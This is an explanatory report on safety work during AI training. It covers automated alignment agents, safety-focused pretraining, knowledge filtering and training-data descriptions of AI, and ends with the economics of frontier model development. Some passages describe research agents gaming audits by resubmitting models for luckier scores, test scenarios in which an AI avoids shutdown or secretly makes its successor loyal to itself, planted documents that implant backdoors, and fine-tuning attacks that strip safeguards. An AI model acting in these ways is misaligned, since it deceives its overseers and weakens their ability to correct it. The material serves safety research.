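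The agents found improvements for all ten failures. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases the models behaved better in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These checks matter because agents that worked towards only one test produced fixes that did not generalise.

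For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of fast trial and error than of who has better ideas. The Gopher team saw fast trial and error as the advantage of working downstream.

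Chen and colleagues also tried this on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets for training it. The best, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the gap between the two versions of Opus 4.8 may be larger on other measures.

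All of these repairs address failures that developers already know how to measure. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, and some may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each attempt at a repair much slower. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), co-written by Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Gopher paper, argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check. AI agents doing this research could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe they had made the next model safe. In Chen's experiment, the monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

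Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the results with Alpaca and Dolly suggest they might not. A cheap first step would be to fine-tune the repaired models on those same datasets and repeat the ten sets of tests.

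## Building safety into pretraining

Further fine-tuning can undo safety training done after pretraining, so some researchers have tried building safety into pretraining instead. The Gopher team's objection still applies, because a mistake in pretraining stays in the model until the next pretraining run. These methods are also expensive to test, because a fair comparison requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the change and one without. Nearly all the public evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

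### Labelling text by quality

The obvious change is to delete bad text from the corpus. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared deletion with four other methods. The best overall was to keep the bad text and label it:

1. A program scores every sentence for a fault, such as toxicity.
2. It puts a marker before the sentence, meaning "good" or "bad" depending on the score.
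3. The model trains on the text and the markers with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker.

A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences, 1,000 of them toxic, and the program catches 900 of the toxic ones. A model that imitated the whole corpus perfectly would write a toxic sentence 1% of the time. After a "good" marker, it would imitate only the 99,100 sentences with that label. These include the 100 toxic sentences the program missed, which limit how clean the output can be, so the model would still write a toxic sentence about 0.1% of the time. The model also learns from the 900 sentences the program caught, but as examples of text with a different label.

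Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Labelling the training text cut the average toxicity score of the models' unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests, but not on programming tests. Deletion also greatly reduced the faults, but it damaged general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

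They also started some models with ordinary pretraining and switched to labelled text for the last half or last tenth of training. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. Models trained with labels throughout were also harder to attack. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to push one as far as it pushed a model given labels only late in training in a single round. But the scores kept rising with every round, so the attacker would probably have kept finding weaknesses.

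The added cost is one pass of the scoring program over the corpus. A scorer with n parameters needs about 2n operations per token, while training a model with N parameters needs about 6N, so scoring adds a fraction of roughly

n / 3N

to the cost of training. In the toxicity experiment the scorer was as large as the model, which makes the fraction a third. The same scorer would add less than 0.1% to the cost of a model with 70 billion parameters.

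### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens of text. They scored web documents from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. A language model rewrote the moderately harmful ones with context and warnings. One rewrite turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst documents became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then articles explaining why such requests are wrong. Finally, the researchers scattered a warning tag through text that was still harmful. When the finished model writes, a search program compares several continuations at each step and drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

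The test was how often the model complied with harmful requests after ordinary safety training followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. Before the mathematics, every version complied almost never. Afterwards the versions differed widely:

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
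| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and the search program | 8.4% |

Training on safe text alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model trained without harmful text cannot recognise a harmful request. The tags also had to be included from the start. When the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

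Rewriting takes more compute than labelling. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute needed to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model. This share also shrinks as the trained model grows, and developers can reuse the text.

The method's effect on ability is less clear. Maini and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks. But Shang and colleagues gave identical post-training to the safety-pretrained model and to SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same design, and found that the first averaged 27.4% on four tests of ability while SmolLM2 averaged 48.0%. On MMLU, the safety-pretrained model scored 26.6%, barely above guessing. Much of the gap probably comes from SmolLM2's larger training set, about 11 trillion tokens, rather than from the safety method. Maini and colleagues' comparison is the better guide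 because it held the training setup fixed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Deletion works much better when the target is a body of technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the model's knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless science. Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a technical list, which was about 8% of the corpus. The second uses a version of ModernBERT, fine-tuned on expert-labelled documents, to select which of those to remove. The strictest variant skips the second stage and removes every flagged document.

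The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model, but the whole filtering run used more GPU time relative to training. It occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model of this size on this much text. But a developer needs to filter a corpus only once, however many models it trains on the result.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team designed the questions carefully because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test.

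The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, for about 10,000 steps. These models still contained much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the team's own post-training safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

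This resistance is strong only by the standards of the field. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run it for that long can run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave one a passage containing the answer, it answered well. This is a serious weakness for any information that is easy to find, because current models routinely search the web. Adding circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of a subject, fixed this weakness. But no combination of safeguards the team tested withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. A company that keeps its weights private could still make use of the weakness by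 supplying the missing documents only to approved biologists.

Maini's model trained only on safe data became less safe, while O'Brien's filtered models became safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them has no other way to learn it. But a model can pick up rudeness, or a readiness to comply with bad requests, from almost any text, because these require no special facts. This explanation fits both results, though nobody has tested it directly.

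### Filtering at larger scales

AI companies have used such filters too, but they publish little about them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies could easily do this work but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

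In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the models' lead over random guessing by 33%, and it left useful abilities intact. If guessing scores 25%, for example, a fall in accuracy from 34% to 31% would be a reduction of that size. This effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the tests and filters differ too much for a direct comparison.

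One difficulty is that dangerous and harmless text often share a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered single tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. A small classifier marks each medical token, and the training loss leaves those tokens out:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

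Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. If a news story about farming has one sentence on food poisoning, the model still learns from the text about farming. A stricter version also replaces the medical tokens with a blank, so the model cannot use them as context.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. The largest model trained with the stricter version predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The trend with size is encouraging, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to relearn the missing medical knowledge.

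The Gopher team had worried that a model trained on filtered text would be worse at spotting what it should avoid. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. (With document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.) Rathi and Radford think the task is easy because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, the model should be poor at distinctions within the missing subject, and it did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could use this method to make a model refuse all medical questions, but not to make it refuse questions on only one branch of medicine.

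Anthropic has also experimented with GRAM, a method for controlling access to dual-use knowledge, which has both helpful and harmful applications. It has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. It warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM or filtering to separate.

### Descriptions of AI in the training text

Web text contains a great deal about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A chatbot is a model predicting what an AI assistant would say, so these descriptions could affect how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. There were four conditions:

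- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained on the same text without most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the corpus.
- The third model trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly.
- The fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

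The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. For each question in the first group, they wrote around 2,800 documents showing good conduct in a similar situation and about as many showing bad conduct. These were news stories, lectures, research papers and fiction. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

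| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, the AI considers the bad action and rejects it. The filtered data contained almost no examples of an AI in a difficult situation, so the model trained on it had little to learn from. The result for the textbook questions matters most because it shows that the model did more than memorise answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the test is not fully independent.

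All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. This ordinary post-training did not close the gap. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time.

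Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples did better than the unfiltered model after post-training, with or without the system prompt. One possible explanation, from earlier work on toxic text, is that training on a lot of bad behaviour makes a model represent it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it more easily. Timing may also matter, because some models trained on the bad examples only near the end of training stayed worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues say they cannot explain all these patterns.

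Training on the good examples modestly reduced ability. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 49%, the filtered one 48%, and the one with good examples throughout 45%. Scores on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%, while instruction-following did not change. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team trained only one model per condition and cannot say how much of the difference is due to chance.

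### What a two-choice test leaves out

The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it indicates almost no preference rather than a tendency to misbehave nearly half the time. The 9% does reflect a real preference, but only for one written option over another.

Such a test shows which action the model predicts an AI assistant will take when the prompt describes both a good and a bad option. It cannot show whether the model would come up with the bad action unprompted, or carry it out over a long task with tools, where nobody points out that there is a decision to make. It also cannot distinguish a model that avoids deception from one that has learned which answer sounds right, or from a deceptive model, since picking the good option would serve that model too. Tice and colleagues say that their metrics reflect propensities rather than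 execution, and that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That stage rewards whatever gets the right answer, so it is the most likely place for good behavior learned in pretraining to weaken. In one harder test, the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Planted documents

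If a developer can change a model's behaviour with 1% of its training text, other people may be able to do the same by putting text where the developer will collect it. A small number of planted documents can leave lasting effects. They might create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which implanted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks.

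A developer's tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model can look normal. Filters for dangerous subjects may not catch planted documents either, since these need not mention anything dangerous. Developers therefore need to know where their text came from as well as what it is about.

### Safety checks written into the corpus

Even a perfectly filtered corpus may not make a model safe, because the model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li and colleagues showed this in June 2026 with an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. They treated the statement that drug B causes heart failure as acceptable, since it warns of a side effect, but treated naming drug B to someone who asks which drug will cause heart failure as harmful. They removed every harmful answer of this kind from the corpus and trained a small model on the rest. Fine-tuning could still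 elicit harmful answers 43.2% of the time, because the model could reverse the facts it had learned. Removing all mention of harmful effects cut this rate to nearly zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

Their alternative is to train the model to check its own output. They cut each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each one. Directly after each passage, they insert its label as a short note saying "safe", or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The document ends after an unsafe passage. The model learns to predict these notes along with the rest of the text, so it writes them into its own answers and stops when it has written something unsafe. In the artificial world, this cut harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2% without reducing accuracy on legitimate questions.

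Li and colleagues then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. Their classifier has 0.6 billion parameters, so by the n/3N rule it added about 12% to the training compute. The model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model given the notes only in post-training. After fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples, Li's model complied with 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and Maini's safety-pretrained model each complied with more than 75%. The advantage held in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

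These results depend on the developer controlling the fine-tuning and how people use the model. Li and colleagues mixed a few of their own examples into each fine-tuning dataset and began every answer with the marker that opens a safety note. Without those two measures, compliance rose to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The method could therefore help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it does little for open-weight models.

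### Passing pretrained safety to another model

If safety from pretraining could move from one model to another, a developer would have to pay for it only once. Shang and colleagues tried this in October 2026, with Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter model as the teacher and ordinary models as students. The student writes an answer to a prompt. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities, p, with the ones the teacher would have given at the same point, q, and reduces the divergence:

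D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. Suppose the student gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.6 and a refusal 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then 0.75. If the student moves to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student receives other training at the same time to preserve its general abilities.

A student model the same size as its teacher kept more of its safety when fine-tuned on school mathematics than the same model did after ordinary safety training. It also kept its general ability, which was far above the teacher's. After fine-tuning, the student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests if it had learned from its own answers and 15.5% if it had learned from the teacher's. The teacher's answers probably worked less well because the teacher never made the mistakes that the student needed to learn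 to correct.

The benefit was smaller in larger students from another model family. For one with 8 billion parameters, compliance after fine-tuning was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% with ordinary safety training. The student gets partial protection against accidents, but not against a determined attack. Once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the smaller student was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training, while the teacher remained much safer.

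A lack of knowledge transferred between models somewhat better. Shang and colleagues used one of the *Deep Ignorance* models to make an ordinary model forget hazardous biology. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the ordinary model's score on the biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, compared with a rise from 28.1% to 36.3% under a standard method of removing knowledge after pretraining. However, the model lost more general ability than it did under the standard method. In this experiment, they did not fine-tune the model on the hazardous biology itself, which would be a harder test.

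### Midtraining and the cost of a second attempt

Midtraining could weaken the Gopher team's objection, because it is short and comes late. Tice and colleagues tried adding their good examples only in midtraining, roughly the last 10% of the run. They also tried adding them afterward, in an extra billion tokens that were half good examples. In the base models, these late additions had a larger effect than spreading examples over the whole run, and they used about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the model with examples throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, and the one with the extra billion tokens chose it 15.2% of the time. Judging by token count, the extra phase takes about 40 GPU-hours, compared with 20,000 for a new run. Average ability fell by 2 points instead of 4.

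Other evidence on timing is mixed. Korbak and colleagues found that using labels only in the last tenth of training worked clearly worse than using them throughout, though their models were very small. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing Maini's rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start of pretraining, after 20% and after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when these interventions began after 20% or 60%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, beginning at the start or after 20% worked best. The search program that relies on the tags worked best when they were used from the start. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of safety-oriented training, a far larger share than midtraining usually gets, so this study does not show that midtraining is enough.

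Repeating midtraining takes little time, but the developer then has to repeat everything that follows. For the larger Olmo 3 model, a second attempt would take about one day, judging by midtraining's share of the training tokens, followed by up to 9 days of post-training. That is still far faster than starting again. For a company that spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as xAI reported for Grok 4, a change in midtraining could mean repeating half the work. The additions made in midtraining would also have to persist through that reinforcement learning, and no published experiment has tested whether they would.

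Midtraining helps least with dangerous knowledge. A model trained on dangerous documents in the first 90% of its training has already learned from them, and filtering the last 10% will not remove that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into the final phase of a filtered model's training and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. Removing too much is easier to correct, because the developer can put the harmless documents back in midtraining. One of the *Deep Ignorance* models got some of its biology this way. A developer who is unsure how much to filter therefore has a reason to filter strictly at first and restore text later.

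## What a frontier model costs to develop

Repeating pretraining to fix a serious fault in a finished frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the final pretraining run is a small part of what an AI company spends on developing a model, and news reports often confuse its cost with the company's other costs.

### Five separate bills

| Bill | What it covers | What makes it grow |
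|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chips and power for the run that produces the released model, including post-training | Larger models, more training text, more reinforcement learning |
| Experiments | Test runs, failed runs, synthetic data, models that never come out | More ideas to test, and tests at larger scale |
| Data | Licences, cleaning, answers and tasks written by professionals | New subjects and harder tasks |
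| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Hiring and competition for researchers |
| Serving users | Chips and power for answering queries | More queries and longer answers |

The first four costs are fixed in the sense that another user adds almost nothing to them. Only the cost of serving grows directly with use.

Even the cost of serving a model is partly fixed, because a company must secure chips before it can answer anyone. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the upfront cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost, so an idle chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one.

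Companies rarely publish all five costs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for the same year, which list costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

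Staff can cost nearly as much as hardware. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, research staff (including their shares in the company) made up 29% to 49% of development costs. Hardware made up 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Data costs are harder to find, and some come later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

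### From FLOP to dollars

Outsiders usually estimate the cost of a run from its training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second into operations per hour.

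A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips would take about 94 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $190 million. This assumes 30% utilisation of each chip's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the run in 39 days.

The estimate depends heavily on chip utilisation and the price per chip-hour, which companies seldom disclose. The same run costs $120 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $560 million at 15% and $3.00. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pretraining because it leaves chips partly idle. At 10% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about $56 million, three times as much as the same amount of pretraining at 30%.

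The formula also helps explain why nearly all the public evidence on safer pretraining comes from small models. Each run in Tice's experiment with stories about AI took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. For the same kind of controlled comparison at 10²⁶ FLOP, a frontier company would have to pay $190 million for a second run, and it would need a good reason to release both models as separate products.

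### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, whose base model the company later used to build R1. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer inputs took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, for a total of $5.576 million.

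The number is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to average about 35% of their 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, so the run needed less than 35% of their actual peak.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out much of the cost of developing it. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also omits salaries, the cost of the data, and serving users. It assumes a $2 rental price, although DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At around $30,000 each, those chips alone would have cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips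 over its history.

The $5.6 million is the cost of V3's final training run alone, and V3 was cheap compared with the final runs of similar models, which is the fair comparison. After R1 came out in January 2025, many people instead compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending across their whole businesses.

### Final runs and the experiments before them

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of compute spending goes to everything before the final training run. They studied OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

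| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

Total spending for the Chinese companies comes from the listing documents. Denain and Wu took the models that each company released in a period starting one quarter later, because companies pay for development some months before release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars with the formula above. They did not know the utilisation or the price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. OpenAI's figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

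These estimates are very uncertain. One of MiniMax's Hailuo video models, for example, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two, but this is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP, and final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, the Allen Institute found a similar split for Olmo 3, with 82% of GPU-hours going to trials, comparisons and failures.

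Followers probably need fewer experiments than a company at the frontier, which has to test many ideas at large scale to find the few that work. They can read the published papers, hear rumours, study how the finished model behaves, or train on its outputs. Even just knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude from more than 13 million exchanges, which would fit the higher share of spending that went to MiniMax's final runs.

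The followers clearly spent less on experiments in dollars, by a factor of more than 20. But if copying let them skip much of the research, final runs should also take up a larger share of their compute budgets. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Safety research competes for the same experimental compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). In the same week, research and development driven by AI itself used about 12%. A single week at one company is limited evidence, and what counts as safety work is partly a matter of judgment.

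### How the cost of a run has grown

Epoch AI estimated the final-run costs of 45 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling about every nine and a half months. These estimates include energy and the wear on the hardware during the run. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high, because most large developers pay less by owning their chips or negotiating cheaper deals.

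More recent estimates suggest slower growth. Poleg, a business writer who charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, finds that the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a factor of about 2 a year, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have multiplied the cost by 18. Growth may really have slowed, since OpenAI and others got large gains from reinforcement learning without much larger pretraining runs. The difference could also come from missing data, because the leading companies now publish very little about their newest models and the database has costs for only some of them.

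### Spreading the cost over releases and users

A developer can amortise a fixed cost, recovering it gradually from everything it sells. Suppose a base model costs $190 million and the company makes four releases from it, spending another $20 million on post-training for each. The total is $270 million, or $67.5 million per release. If each release had its own base model, each would cost $210 million. OpenAI reportedly saved money this way by building several reasoning models on GPT-4o.

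The number of users makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that serving one query costs half a cent:

| Queries over the models' lifetime | Development cost per query | Serving cost per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 cents | 0.5 cents | 27.5 cents |
| 100 billion | 0.27 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.77 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.027 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.527 cents |

Development is almost the whole cost of a model that answers a billion queries, but a very small share of the cost of one that answers a trillion. At a trillion queries, the company would save more by making each answer 10% cheaper to serve than by getting the training runs for free.

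These figures include only the final runs. If final runs use a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the total development cost is $2.7 billion, or 2.7 cents per query over 100 billion queries. The company also has to earn this money back before its customers switch to a better model. If demand is steady, a base model used for six months answers a third as many queries as one used for eighteen.

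### Why developers train small models for longer

Chinchilla's ratio minimises training compute, but a developer with many users cares about training and serving together. Training takes about 6ND operations and serving takes about 2N per token, so the total for a model that processes T tokens in its lifetime is

total compute = 6ND + 2NT

The refitted Chinchilla formula, which has larger exponents, shows how much extra text a smaller model needs to match a larger one. The table compares three models that should all reach Chinchilla's loss. The last three columns give total compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, each for a different number of tokens processed for users.

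| Parameters | Training tokens | 1 trillion tokens served | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.7 | 2.0 | 14.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 30% more compute to train than the 70-billion-parameter one, but half as much for each token it serves. Its total compute is lower once it has served more than about 2.5 trillion tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, an even smaller model uses less compute overall, even though training it takes five times as much as training the 70-billion-parameter model.

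This works only up to a point. By the same formula, a model with 8 billion parameters could never reach Chinchilla's loss, however much text it trained on, because its size alone keeps its loss too high. The bottom row also extrapolates well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and few developers have 29 trillion tokens of good text for one model. Many settle somewhere in between, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3.

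Smaller models have other advantages that the formula leaves out. They answer faster and fit on fewer chips. They also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since the model must generate many answers during training.

### The lasting cost of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Toby Ord argues that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to make good use of this extra length, and that this changes the economics of AI. A developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but it has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers.

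Ord tested this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He first estimated how much better the reasoning model did when its answers were no longer than the older model's, then how much more it improved when its answers were longer.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
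| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. In the amortisation example, that would raise the serving cost of a query from half a cent to 15 cents, and having more users would not lower it. The evidence covers only one pair of models, and the comparison depends on Ord's guess about which model Anthropic started from.

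Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the first improvement would take another 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000-fold in all.

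Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities often cost a lot per query but argues that this cost doesn't last. Developers can train smaller models on a large model's reasoning, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

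According to the same reply, the factor of 10,000 is doubtful because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and Ord read the slopes off a handful of points. Training methods have also improved since o1. In one small-scale comparison, a better method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

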